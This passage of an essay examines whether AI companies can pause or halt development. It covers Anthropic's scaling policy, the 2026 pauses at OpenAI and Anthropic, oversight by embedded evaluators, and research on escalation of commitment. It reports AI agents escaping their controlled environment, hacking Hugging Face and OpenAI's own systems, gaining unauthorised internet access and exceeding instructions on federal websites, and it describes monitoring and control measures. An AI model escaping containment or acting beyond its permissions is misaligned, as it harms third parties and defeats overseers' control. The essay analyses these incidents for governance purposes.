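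Anthropic called the RSP a living document from the beginning, so readers should have expected revisions. But this revision removed the policy's central obligation, while most revisions to a safety rule change how a company meets it. Anthropic also made the change early, since it said in February that the situation it feared, pausing while careless rivals went ahead, had not yet arisen.

The conflict hypothesis fits this history fairly well. The commitment required little sacrifice in 2023, when the highest thresholds seemed distant, and Anthropic gave it up as those thresholds came closer. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He didn't say what evidence would convince it, so this promise is even vaguer than DuPont's.

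### The steps each rule covered

| Rule | Noticing | Deciding | Carrying out | Keeping to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | An example of a trigger, but nobody to watch for it | OpenAI | Terms to be agreed with the rival | No provision |
| OpenAI's board in 2023 | Relied on what executives told directors | A majority of directors | Relied on staff who could leave | No protection against a revolt |
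| Anthropic's RSP, 2023 to 2025 | Regular tests against thresholds | A pause if safeguards were not ready, as judged by Anthropic | Pause training or deployment | Anthropic could amend the rule |
| Anthropic's RSP from 2026 | Risk Reports, with some outside review | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and trust | Delay in two narrow situations | One of the two delays ends if a rival catches up |

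Anthropic's rules were best at covering how to notice a reason to stop. None of the companies' rules dealt well with keeping to a decision to stop, although a pause becomes harder to sustain the longer competitors keep working. South Africa didn't face this pressure when it dismantled its nuclear weapons, because no rival was waiting to take its place. The biologists who paused some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 did face competition, and they handled it by asking all other researchers to pause too.

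### Pausing together

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that AI developers test their most advanced models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause some of its work and notify the others, who would pause related work too. They would then study the danger and resume only when they had adequate safeguards. Because the others would also pause, a developer would not fall behind by reporting a problem and would have much less incentive to overlook it.

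Alaga and Schuett described four arrangements under which AI companies would pause if a model failed tests. Companies could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with one another, or all hire the same auditor and promise to pause if any client's model failed. Or a government could require the tests and the pause by law.

Voluntary agreements between AI companies to stop may be illegal. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to withhold new products looks much like a cartel's agreement to restrict supply. A safety motive may not help. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, and rejected its defence that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The authorities have also had reason to suspect companies that agree to develop a technology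 more slowly. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls.

A narrow agreement about testing is easier to defend under antitrust law than one that sets the pace of research, and companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge their plans. Anthropic's appendix on competitors probably carries less risk, because Anthropic decides alone how to respond to what others do. Acting alone also makes the appendix weaker, since no competitor has promised anything in return. A legal requirement would avoid most of the antitrust problem and bind companies that would never volunteer, but it would apply only within the government's own territory.

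## The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

OpenAI stopped part of its training twice in 2026, for two weeks in the summer and for eleven days in September. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had put off training its next model until January. No government ordered these pauses, and both companies released new models in the same months. AI companies had held back finished models before, but these pauses interrupted the development of new ones.

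| What stopped | How long | When the company announced it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, probably between 20 July and 6 August | 18 August |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold in August, later status unclear | 18 August |
| OpenAI's training and evaluation of its most capable models | About 20 September to 1 October | 25 September (restart announced 23 October) |
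| The start of pretraining for Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | 30 November |

### OpenAI's first pause

During a test in July, AI agents built by OpenAI left their controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. OpenAI apparently had not known what the agents were doing in the months beforehand, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). On 20 July, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after finding that agents had also compromised its own research systems. It later restored the service with much tighter restrictions.

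On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. The pause had already ended. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial, error and reward, comes after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns from data. The announcement did not mention any pause in pretraining. OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller ones to study how its models behaved. Other research and work on products for customers continued.

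OpenAI would not say when its two-week slowdown had begun or when it would end, according to The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*, which relays a Guardian report. OpenAI later published a chart of its computing that suggests the pause fell between 20 July and 6 August.

A second reason for caution emerged on 7 August, when OpenAI disclosed that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. Its Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy like Anthropic's RSP, required it to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A written promise therefore helped to slow a leading developer, which Anthropic's old promise to pause had never done. But OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks later,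 on 3 September, with stronger safeguards and extra monitoring, according to Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail*.

OpenAI paused voluntarily. Sam Altman, its chief executive, presented the pause as keeping a commitment to step in when the models' abilities advanced faster than the company's safety work. About a week before the August announcement, Senator Bernie Sanders had written to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta demanding that they stop developing AI. The letter probably came too late to cause the two-week pause, but it may have encouraged OpenAI to publicise the decision.

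OpenAI also introduced new rules for responding to warnings. An automated monitor alerts the safety, security and research teams to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, and they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The burden of proof therefore now falls on those who want to continue, as in the US Navy's submarine programme and unlike at NASA before the shuttle accidents. However, the Navy leaves the final decision to people with no delivery date to meet, whereas OpenAI's research team, which helps assess the alerts, has a strong interest in continuing.

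### Where the computing power went

OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. It estimated that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models being monitored. Experts told Forlini that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size.

The best evidence of what the restrictions did comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September. The shutdown of 20 July caused a sharp fall in the computing used for reinforcement learning, and most of what Astra still used over the next two and a half weeks was for testing safety and security improvements. In the week after the restrictions of 7 August, the computing allocated to Astra fell by a further 59.2%, but the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, enough to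 make up about 85% of the loss.

These percentages also show how large the overall reduction was. If *A* is the computing that Astra used before 7 August and *O* is what the other models used, then

0.85 × 0.592*A* ≈ 0.172*O*

so *O* was about 2.9 times *A*, and Astra had been using roughly a quarter of the total. The part of the loss that nothing replaced was 0.15 × 0.592*A*, or about 2% of all the computing in the analysis. The restrictions slowed work on Astra considerably and hardly reduced OpenAI's reinforcement learning as a whole.

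OpenAI drew this conclusion itself, and noted that its researchers had found other uses for the computing power they could no longer devote to Astra. This is a shallow kind of redirection, because the people and machines moved from one model to another while the company's goal stayed the same.

OpenAI's researchers were also getting much more help from AI during these weeks. A chart in the same publication shows that the median researcher's daily use of coding agents rose from about $150 worth in July to about $600 worth in late August. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, guessed that staff had gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. By mid-August the agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a human researcher. The number of experiments per active researcher that month was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI cautions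 that such figures are easier to collect than to interpret, and it had also acquired more computing power. Even so, the figures suggest that research at the laboratory had not stopped.

### The September pause

On 2 September one of OpenAI's research models briefly gained limited internet access it was not supposed to have, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. OpenAI later gave this as the reason for its second pause.

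Reports differ on when that pause began. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, placed the decision a few hours after OpenAI disclosed on Friday 25 September that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites in the summer. But OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that this was 11 days after the pause began. That would put the start at about 20 September. The likeliest explanation is that OpenAI stopped on the 20th and told the public on the 25th.

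If so, OpenAI kept training for about 18 days after the incident that it says caused the pause, though it may have needed some of that time to investigate. It launched GPT-6 Astra the day after the incident.

The second pause was wider than the first, covering evaluation as well as training. OpenAI also stopped some internal use of its most capable models. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and said it expected to have to pause again. While training was stopped, teams of AI agents tested the company's defences and found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. Training then resumed without internet access.

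Nobody outside the company could confirm that the condition had been met. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that an earlier pilot review had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards it was using, but that the reviewers had not verified the repairs. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it had happened.

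It is also unclear whether OpenAI has started the largest run, which it put on hold in the summer. In August its head of safety, Mia Glaese, said the company was very far from back to normal. The October announcement covered reinforcement learning on "frontier models" in general, which might include that run, but the reports of the restart do not mention it. OpenAI has said less about this pause than about its others. If the run is still on hold, the pause is the company's longest and probably its most expensive.

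### The call to pace the frontier

By then, senior people at both companies were publicly arguing for a slower pace. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (6 September 2026) that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting an AI system to do what people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become more common until the industry had shared safety standards. He wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but he thought that governments would also have to act together.

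Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, pointed out that this appeared on the same day as OpenAI's figures on how fast AI was speeding up its research. Alongside those figures, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" and was making strong progress towards a fully automated researcher by March 2028.

Pachocki argues in defence that automated researchers could also work on alignment. He says OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics if it put more effort into that, but it gives priority to automated research because safety is urgent. This shows that a developer can choose what its models become good at. In a commentary also called *An Alien Mind* (2026), Mowshowitz approved of the warning but objected that OpenAI was hardly steering away from self-improving AI, since a system that can do alignment research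 can probably do other AI research too.

On 12 September, six days after Pachocki's essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. He also proposed that democratic governments and the industry govern the pace of development together, and that the United States seek agreement with China on safety while keeping its controls on exports to China.

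Amodei's rivals backed him within hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work. None of them gave a date or a speed. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, the call was either a bid to have regulation written in their favour or an election-season trick.

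President Trump rejected the idea. After talks with Chinese President Xi Jinping later that month, he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China and intended to stay there.

Trump and Xi agreed to share information about the dangers of AI, and Amodei has welcomed a hotline between the two countries for reporting incidents. But Berkowitz found nobody in China calling for a similar slowdown. When the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, the Chinese account said that AI should remain "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Accepting this doesn't require a government to train models more slowly.

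Amodei accepts a limit on how far American companies should slow down. He wrote that if they gave up more than their lead over Chinese developers, projects associated with the Communist Party would pull ahead. That lead is generally six to twelve months, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. On this reasoning, American companies could accept a pause of six weeks but not one of two years, however dangerous the technology looks.

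### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic had already held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. That was a decision about when to let customers use a model, as was the late release of its first Claude.

In August it went a little further by suspending some of its hacking tests and a few high-risk training environments, after its models took unauthorised actions in several cases. It restarted most of the training after improving monitoring and isolation, according to *Axios* (2026), a summary of American coverage by the Azerbaijani news agency Report.

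The larger delay came in the autumn, when Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining comes first, so postponing it can delay every later stage. Amodei announced the decision on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and said that no security incident, or credible fear of one, had prompted it. Before starting, Anthropic wanted to meet a higher standard for both protecting the model from theft and aligning it.

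Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees from building models to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive work and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. This is a more substantial redirection than OpenAI's in August, because it moved people from making models more capable to working on controlling them. It is also easy to reverse, since those employees still work for the same company and have the same skills.

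Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before a new model may help to build its successor, which gives staff some time to study the model before it influences the next one. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days for a much more capable model. Anthropic's own wait may be shorter because a company that waited three months alone would lose more than one whose rivals had to wait too, but Amodei evidently thinks that two weeks is too short as a general rule.

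Anthropic's commercial work continued. It released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, the same month that the new training run should have started. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra that month. Google's Hassabis had endorsed the September essay, and on 10 November Google announced a robotics model, Gemini Robotics 2.5. The model does not compete directly with Claude, but Google gave no sign of waiting for Anthropic. Meta had not waited for OpenAI in the summer either, when PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted Meta's acceleration with OpenAI's slowdown.

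### How much the companies gave up

Critics can point out that each company decided when to stop, what to fix and when it had fixed enough. OpenAI resumed when it was confident in its own safeguards. Anthropic chose January before anyone outside the company could judge whether it would be ready by then. As with DuPont's promise to stop making CFCs, each company was judging the evidence while also bearing the cost of stopping.

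The pauses also did little visible harm to business. The companies kept releasing new models, because a developer that stops training one generation can still finish and sell the one before it. Critics add that share prices rose, which suggests that investors did not expect the slowdown to cost much. The companies also had something to gain from pausing. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Sanders, for example, wanted to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI.

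Most of these points have reasonable replies. Leading American developers are often only a few months apart, so six weeks is a significant part of a lead. OpenAI says that its September pause had a "real competitive cost", and complains that it makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026)). Altman also said in September that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do. Companies postpone listings for many reasons, but this postponement delayed a chance to raise a great deal of money. Rising share prices are weak evidence, since investors may have welcomed a lower risk of accidents or harsh regulation.

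Both companies also published unflattering information. OpenAI released figures showing that its computing had moved to other models. Anthropic admitted in its share prospectus that it had reached its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so the company had more reason to be accurate there than in a blog post. But under the policy Anthropic had adopted in February, the disclosure did not oblige it to delay anything.

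The timing of the announcements supports the critics. OpenAI disclosed its first pause after it had ended, its second about five days after it started, and the restart three weeks after it happened. Anthropic announced its delay on the last day of the month in which training should have begun. Nobody outside the companies could check at the time what had stopped, or object that a company was restarting too soon. None of this suggests that the pauses were invented, and OpenAI's chart is detailed evidence that at least one was real.

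The pauses probably did set the companies back, but only slightly. They gave up some weeks of work on their newest models at a time when they had other models to sell and other experiments to run. Anthropic's delay is better evidence of restraint than OpenAI's pause, because no accident had forced it. OpenAI stopped after its own agents had hacked another company, when carrying on as before would have been hard to defend.

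### What outsiders could check

Embedded evaluators could resolve some of these doubts. With access to a company's computing records, they could check whether a training run had stopped and what the computers were doing instead. They could ask staff said to have moved to safety work what they were now working on, compare the company's public account of a risk with the evidence behind it, and read the internal objections to a restart.

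Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI has made a similar commitment. In a response to Amodei's second essay, Mowshowitz calls this an excellent promise that has fallen somewhat short in practice. The companies let evaluators in but have not given them the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets. An evaluator who visits several rivals could indeed carry valuable ideas between them. But if the company decides which records are too sensitive to share, an evaluator cannot be sure that the withheld ones are harmless.

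Evaluators also lack the power to stop anything. In South Africa, the auditor of the nuclear dismantling reported directly to the president who had ordered it. An embedded evaluator reports to the company and perhaps to the public. A public report can embarrass a company that restarts too early, but a determined company could put up with that.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump on 29 September, promotes similar checks across the industry. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Trump signed the accord within days of ruling out a slowdown, so he evidently regards inspection as a separate matter. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their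 internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The auditors could eventually establish whether a company has the controls it claims and whether its staff follow them. Doing the same work at all six companies could also help address OpenAI's complaint that it knows nothing about its rivals' standards. But a company with excellent controls can still train as fast as it likes. To verify a slower pace, auditors would need an agreed measure of pace, which the dates announced so far do not provide.

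OpenAI has suggested a measure. On the day that Amodei published his second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with proof of adequate safeguards before a developer crosses each one. They would define the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its usual definition is

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

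where *N* is the number of words in the text and *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower score.

Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and is harder to argue about than a word like "dangerous". But Pachocki admits that it is difficult to compare between laboratories and does not measure the gains that models make by reasoning step by step. OpenAI also calculates its figures on its own internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. Altman and Brockman also did not say who would verify the limits or what would happen to a company that ignored them.

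Amodei welcomed the measure but wants a law that gives the decision to regulators. They could block a model's training, internal use or release, and government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. Anthropic has thus asked for an overseer with more power over it than any embedded evaluator has. Until Congress passes such a law, the request puts little burden on the company, but it undercuts the argument that self-regulation is enough.

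### Whether a short pause shows an ability to halt

The 2026 pauses are good evidence about some of the steps in stopping. OpenAI was able to shut down a training service quickly, and by its own measure its use of computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply. The company also delayed work its researchers valued, without a staff revolt like the one in 2023. This was less resistance than simple structural inertia would lead one to expect from a company that exists to build AI.

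OpenAI was less impressive at noticing problems. It first stopped after its agents had done harm outside the company, and it took more than two weeks to stop after the incident of 2 September. It has since expanded its monitoring and made it easier for staff to interrupt a suspicious run. These changes should help with sudden, visible dangers, but they would help less with gradual ones, such as AI research speeding up until people could no longer follow it, because there may never be a single event that triggers an alert.

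The pauses provide the least evidence about whether an organisation can keep to a decision. Everyone at OpenAI knew that training would resume, so nobody's job or life's work was at risk. The staff and computers stayed in place, ready to start again. A halt would leave thousands of people and an enormous amount of hardware without their current work, and OpenAI's figures show how quickly the company finds other uses for both. Pausing may even make a halt less likely, if each repaired flaw leads managers to expect that they can repair the next one too. NASA grew more confident in this way with every safe flight.

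Short pauses could also make longer ones easier. A company that has stopped several times knows which systems to shut down and who has to agree, and its investors are used to delays. Pachocki wants the industry to build tools for coordinating a slower pace across laboratories and countries, and it is easier to practise with pauses of two weeks than to start with one of two years. The biologists of 1974 had never organised a moratorium before, and theirs held for seven months.

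Neither company claims to be preparing for a halt. Anthropic has promised to stop if it concludes that nobody can build AI safely, and Mowshowitz asks how it would ever find that out. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control by building it, and that every leading laboratory should be willing to say the same. They did not name a result that would make them abandon superintelligence.

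A stronger test would be a pause with no restart date, begun while a rival was catching up. The computers would stand idle or be used for something else, and an outsider would confirm this. Anthropic faces a smaller test in January, when it will have to choose between its schedule and its own standard if its new safeguards are not ready.

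## Experiments and records of many projects

The cases so far suggest why particular builders stopped or carried on, but nobody can rerun them with one condition changed. Experimenters can approximate this on a small scale by asking people whether to continue an imaginary project. Studies of many companies or technologies can show whether a pattern holds beyond a few famous cases.

### Staw's experiment on commitment

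Psychologists have mostly tested one part of the conflict hypothesis, escalation of commitment to a failing project. Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, asked 240 business students to play the chief financial officer of a company with falling profits. The company could give an extra $10 million for research and development to only one of its two divisions, consumer products or industrial products. The students saw ten years of sales and earnings for each. The scenario then moved forward five years, and the students split another $20 million between the divisions as they liked.

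Staw had about half the students make the first choice themselves, while the rest read that somebody else had made it. Within each group, some learned that the chosen division had since done badly and the other had recovered, and some learned the reverse.

In *Escalation Bias*, Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993) report that students who had made the first choice put 64.8% of the $20 million in new money into their division after bad news and 46.0% after good news. Bad news raised that share less among students who had inherited someone else's choice. The usual explanation is that people who feel responsible for a setback want to prove that their original decision was right.

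But the students may not have been making a mistake. They could not tell from the information they were given which division would earn more from the next dollar, and a division in trouble might need the money more. Armstrong and colleagues point out that a student could justify investing in either. Staw's experiment showed that responsibility changed people's choices, but not that it made those choices worse.

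### Attempts to repeat the result

Other researchers have had mixed success in reproducing Staw's finding. In the mid-1980s, Singer and Singer gave 96 people the version of his experiment in which participants had made the first investment choice themselves and it had gone badly. They put 46% of the new money into that same choice, compared with 64.8% in Staw's experiment.

Armstrong and colleagues then used Staw's materials with 365 business students in the United States and New Zealand, changing the subject to advertising or product design. They also told some students that five quarters had passed instead of five years, to test whether people stick with a project because it has not had time to work. The table gives the average share of the $20 million that students put back into their own first choice.

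| Decision | Time passed | After bad news | After good news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development (Staw's original) | Five years | 64.8% | 46.0% |
| Advertising, MBA students | Five years | 57.8% | 58.8% |
| Advertising, undergraduates | Five years | 55.5% | 64.8% |
| Advertising, undergraduates | Five quarters | 64.3% | 53.6% |
| Advertising, New Zealand undergraduates | Five years | 49.8% | 50.4% |
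| Advertising, New Zealand undergraduates | Five quarters | 58.1% | 54.2% |
| Product design, New Zealand undergraduates | Five years | 45.8% | 48.5% |
| Product design, New Zealand undergraduates | Five quarters | 47.5% | 56.3% |

Students put more into their first choice after bad news in only two of the seven new comparisons, and both differences were small enough to be due to chance. Across the seven, they reinvested an average of 54% after bad news and 55% after good news.

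Those seven comparisons could not test whether responsibility matters, because every student in them had made the first choice. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers tested this in Economics and Business Review (2021) by giving Staw's scenario in Polish to another sample of 365. Participants put more money into the chosen product when it had done well, and who had chosen it made no detectable difference. Unlike Staw's students, they did not have to justify their first choice in writing. If people become committed partly by defending a decision, leaving out this step may have weakened any effect of responsibility.

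Neither group had any of its own money at stake. In *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, Martens and Orzen (2021) used experimental economics methods and found that people reacted differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and they had made the original investment. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, found partial support for Staw's result.

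*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) is a meta-analysis that combines results from more than three decades of this research. It compares many possible causes and the theories behind them. Besides responsibility, people may continue because of how much they have already spent, or because doing nothing after bad news feels wrong. *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* looks only at past spending. It combines 20 experiments and finds a large effect, which was stronger when the imaginary project involved information technology.

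Meta-analyses can exaggerate an effect if journals are more willing to publish experiments that find one. Combining studies of different causes also does little to settle the dispute about Staw's original claim that personal responsibility makes people escalate. Past spending probably influences decisions in many settings, but the evidence for Staw's claim is weaker than readers might expect from the fame of his experiment.

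### How past spending should and does affect a decision

Suppose a company has spent $80 million on a new machine. Finishing it will cost another $40 million, with an even chance of producing a machine worth $60 million and otherwise nothing. The company should continue only if

*pV* > *C*

where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is the value of the finished machine and *C* is the cost still to come. Here *pV* is 0.5 × $60 million, or $30 million, which is less than $40 million, so the company should stop. It loses $80 million if it stops and an average of $90 million if it continues. The $80 million is gone either way and makes no difference to the comparison, which is why economists call it a sunk cost.

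Now suppose the manager who approved the project would rather lose another $15 million of the company's money than admit the first $80 million was wasted. Continuing loses only $10 million more on average, so the manager continues. A successor who had nothing to do with the first decision would stop.

Past spending can rationally affect the decision because it reduces the remaining cost. If the company has already built most of the machine and can finish it for $20 million, continuing gains an average of $10 million from that point. The project as a whole still loses $70 million, but stopping would lose $80 million. The leaders of the Manhattan Project were in a similar position by late 1944, when most of the plants already existed. Persistence alone therefore does not show that a builder is irrationally committed.

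The calculation also leaves out everyone outside the company. If finishing the machine carries a 1% chance of doing $3 billion of damage to other people, their expected loss is $30 million. On average, spending the last $20 million still gains the company $10 million, but it costs society as a whole $20 million. An unbiased manager would continue unless somebody made the company bear that risk. Experiments on escalation mostly study decisions that are bad for the project's own backers, so they provide little evidence about this conflict of interest.

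### Changing who decides, or fixing a rule

If people continue a failing project to defend an earlier decision, giving the next decision to someone else should help. *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) tested this and four other remedies on senior executives deciding whether to withdraw a failing new product. The executives tended strongly to continue, so the problem is not limited to students.

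Giving the executives better information or having them choose their own stopping rule at the product's launch did little to reduce this tendency. Committing them in advance to a predetermined rule worked better, and bringing in a new person to make the decision was slightly more effective still. No remedy removed the bias completely.

DuPont and Anthropic both wrote the conditions under which they would stop, so the weakness of self-chosen rules matters for them. People who set their own rule can make it lenient or reinterpret it later, though the experiment does not show which the executives did. Anthropic also changed its rule, which an executive in a short experiment has little chance to do. A condition written by someone else, such as the 1975 federal task force's condition on CFCs, is closer to the kind of rule that worked.

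In 1989, Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested advice by Staw and his colleague Jerry Ross inside a working organisation. They found only conditional support for making different people responsible for the first decision and the next one. Reducing the risk that a project would fail did not help. According to Armstrong and colleagues, the study also found no general tendency to invest more after bad news, perhaps because the participants were making a familiar kind of decision. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a database of replication studies, records a mixed result for a 2022 study by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt on whether a change of responsibility reduces escalation.

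Another approach is to make failure less threatening to the person who has to admit it. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several remedies and found this to be among the most effective. Their finding supports the argument that the threat of a pause discouraged Anthropic from noticing danger. But removing that threat can also remove the obligation to stop. An organisation could avoid this by protecting staff who report a danger while keeping the rule that their report triggers a pause.

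Leaders may also persist because other people admire persistence. *Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) reports three experiments with 3,888 participants, in which people who stuck with a course of action despite poor prospects earned more trust. A chief executive who keeps investing in a project may therefore know its prospects are poor but want to protect a reputation for reliability.

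In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that persisting with a failing project and abandoning a promising one too early had different effects on how managers handled the next project. Organisations usually find it easier to learn from persisting too long, because a project that continues to fail leaves a visible loss, while nobody knows for certain what an abandoned project would have achieved.

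### Why a company with one product may push it on

Drug companies test many drugs in similar stages and drop most of them, which makes it possible to compare their real decisions. Ilan Guedj and David Scharfstein's 2004 working paper, *Organizational Scope and Investment*, studied 235 cancer drugs that entered clinical trials between 1990 and 2002. It compared established companies with smaller ones that had not yet successfully developed a drug.

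The smaller companies were more likely to move a drug from phase I, which mainly tests safety, to phase II, which looks for signs that it works. Their phase II results were less promising, and their drugs were less likely to reach the large trials of phase III or win approval. The difference was greater for small companies with large cash reserves.

Guedj and Scharfstein concluded that managers with only one viable drug were reluctant to give it up. Ending its development might close the company and cost them their jobs, even if shareholders would be better off taking back the remaining cash. A manager at a large company can move the staff to another drug. The finding about cash fits this explanation, since a company with plenty of money can continue without persuading new investors. The comparison also fits what structural inertia predicts for single-purpose builders.

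Other explanations are possible. Small companies may start with weaker or more experimental drugs, or sell the rights to their best ones to larger firms. Their shareholders may also want to risk another trial, because if the company is worth almost nothing without its drug, they have little more to lose and much to gain if the trial succeeds.

Large companies do not always stop projects for good scientific reasons either. Joachim Vollmer, an industry executive quoted in Pharmaceutical Executive, lists new competition and a revised portfolio strategy among the reasons for ending a trial, along with harm to patients and poor results. A company with many drugs might drop a promising one because another would be more profitable to develop. Having other products means a company loses less by stopping a project, but it may still stop the wrong one.

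### Surveys of technologies that people did not pursue

Experiments and drug trials concern ordinary business decisions. Two surveys of restraint cover more important technologies, but they choose their cases less systematically. Matthijs Maas's essay for Verfassungsblog lists many publicly documented candidates and groups them by the apparent reason for the delay or abandonment. Maas describes the essay as work in progress.

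Many of the delays on the list happened without anyone deciding to hold back. The flying shuttle was introduced only in 1733, after some five thousand years of weaving, apparently because nobody had seen the opportunity earlier. Electric cars sold as well as petrol cars in the United States in the 1900s, then fell behind, partly because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine and better for touring. Early research on neural networks may have lost decades because money and suitable hardware went to a rival approach to AI. These cases show that a useful technology can arrive late, but they are poor evidence that a builder can choose to stop.

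The projects that were deliberately abandoned are more relevant. According to Maas, the United States decided not to pursue nuclear-powered cruise missiles and several space-based missile defences because of treaty commitments and concerns about risk. A Soviet committee ended OGAS, an early plan for something like the internet. Conflicts of interest among the French elite helped end work on hovertrains. Bureaucratic infighting also delayed India's nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union's first intercontinental missiles.

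Governments and their agencies made most of these decisions, as the outside-authority hypothesis predicts. But Maas finds genuine concern about risks, treaties, international standing or public pressure in only a few cases. In the others, the cause was political instability, infighting, diplomatic bargaining, or a belief that the technology would not work, would cost too much or would duplicate something else. Projects that ended for these reasons do not show that an organisation could stop one because it was dangerous.

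AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* examines fewer technologies in more detail. The research group looked for cases where someone had a strong incentive to develop or use a technology but held back, and its researcher Jeffrey Heninger studied three of them.

| Technology | Estimated value | Who held it back | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering, here cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion | Climate scientists and activists | Doubts about safety and a taboo on research |
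| Nuclear power | Tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year in some countries | Legislators and regulators, under public pressure | Fear of accidents |
| Human challenge trials, which deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine | Many thousands of lives and billions or trillions of dollars during the Covid-19 pandemic | Ethics review boards | Medical ethics, shaped by past abuses |

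In all three cases, people other than the likely builders did much of the stopping. AI Impacts attributes their success mainly to social norms, especially when regulation backed them up. A drug company that infected volunteers against the rules would have risked its standing in medicine as well as a fine. Regulators also had reason to be cautious, because people rarely blame them for blocking something useful.

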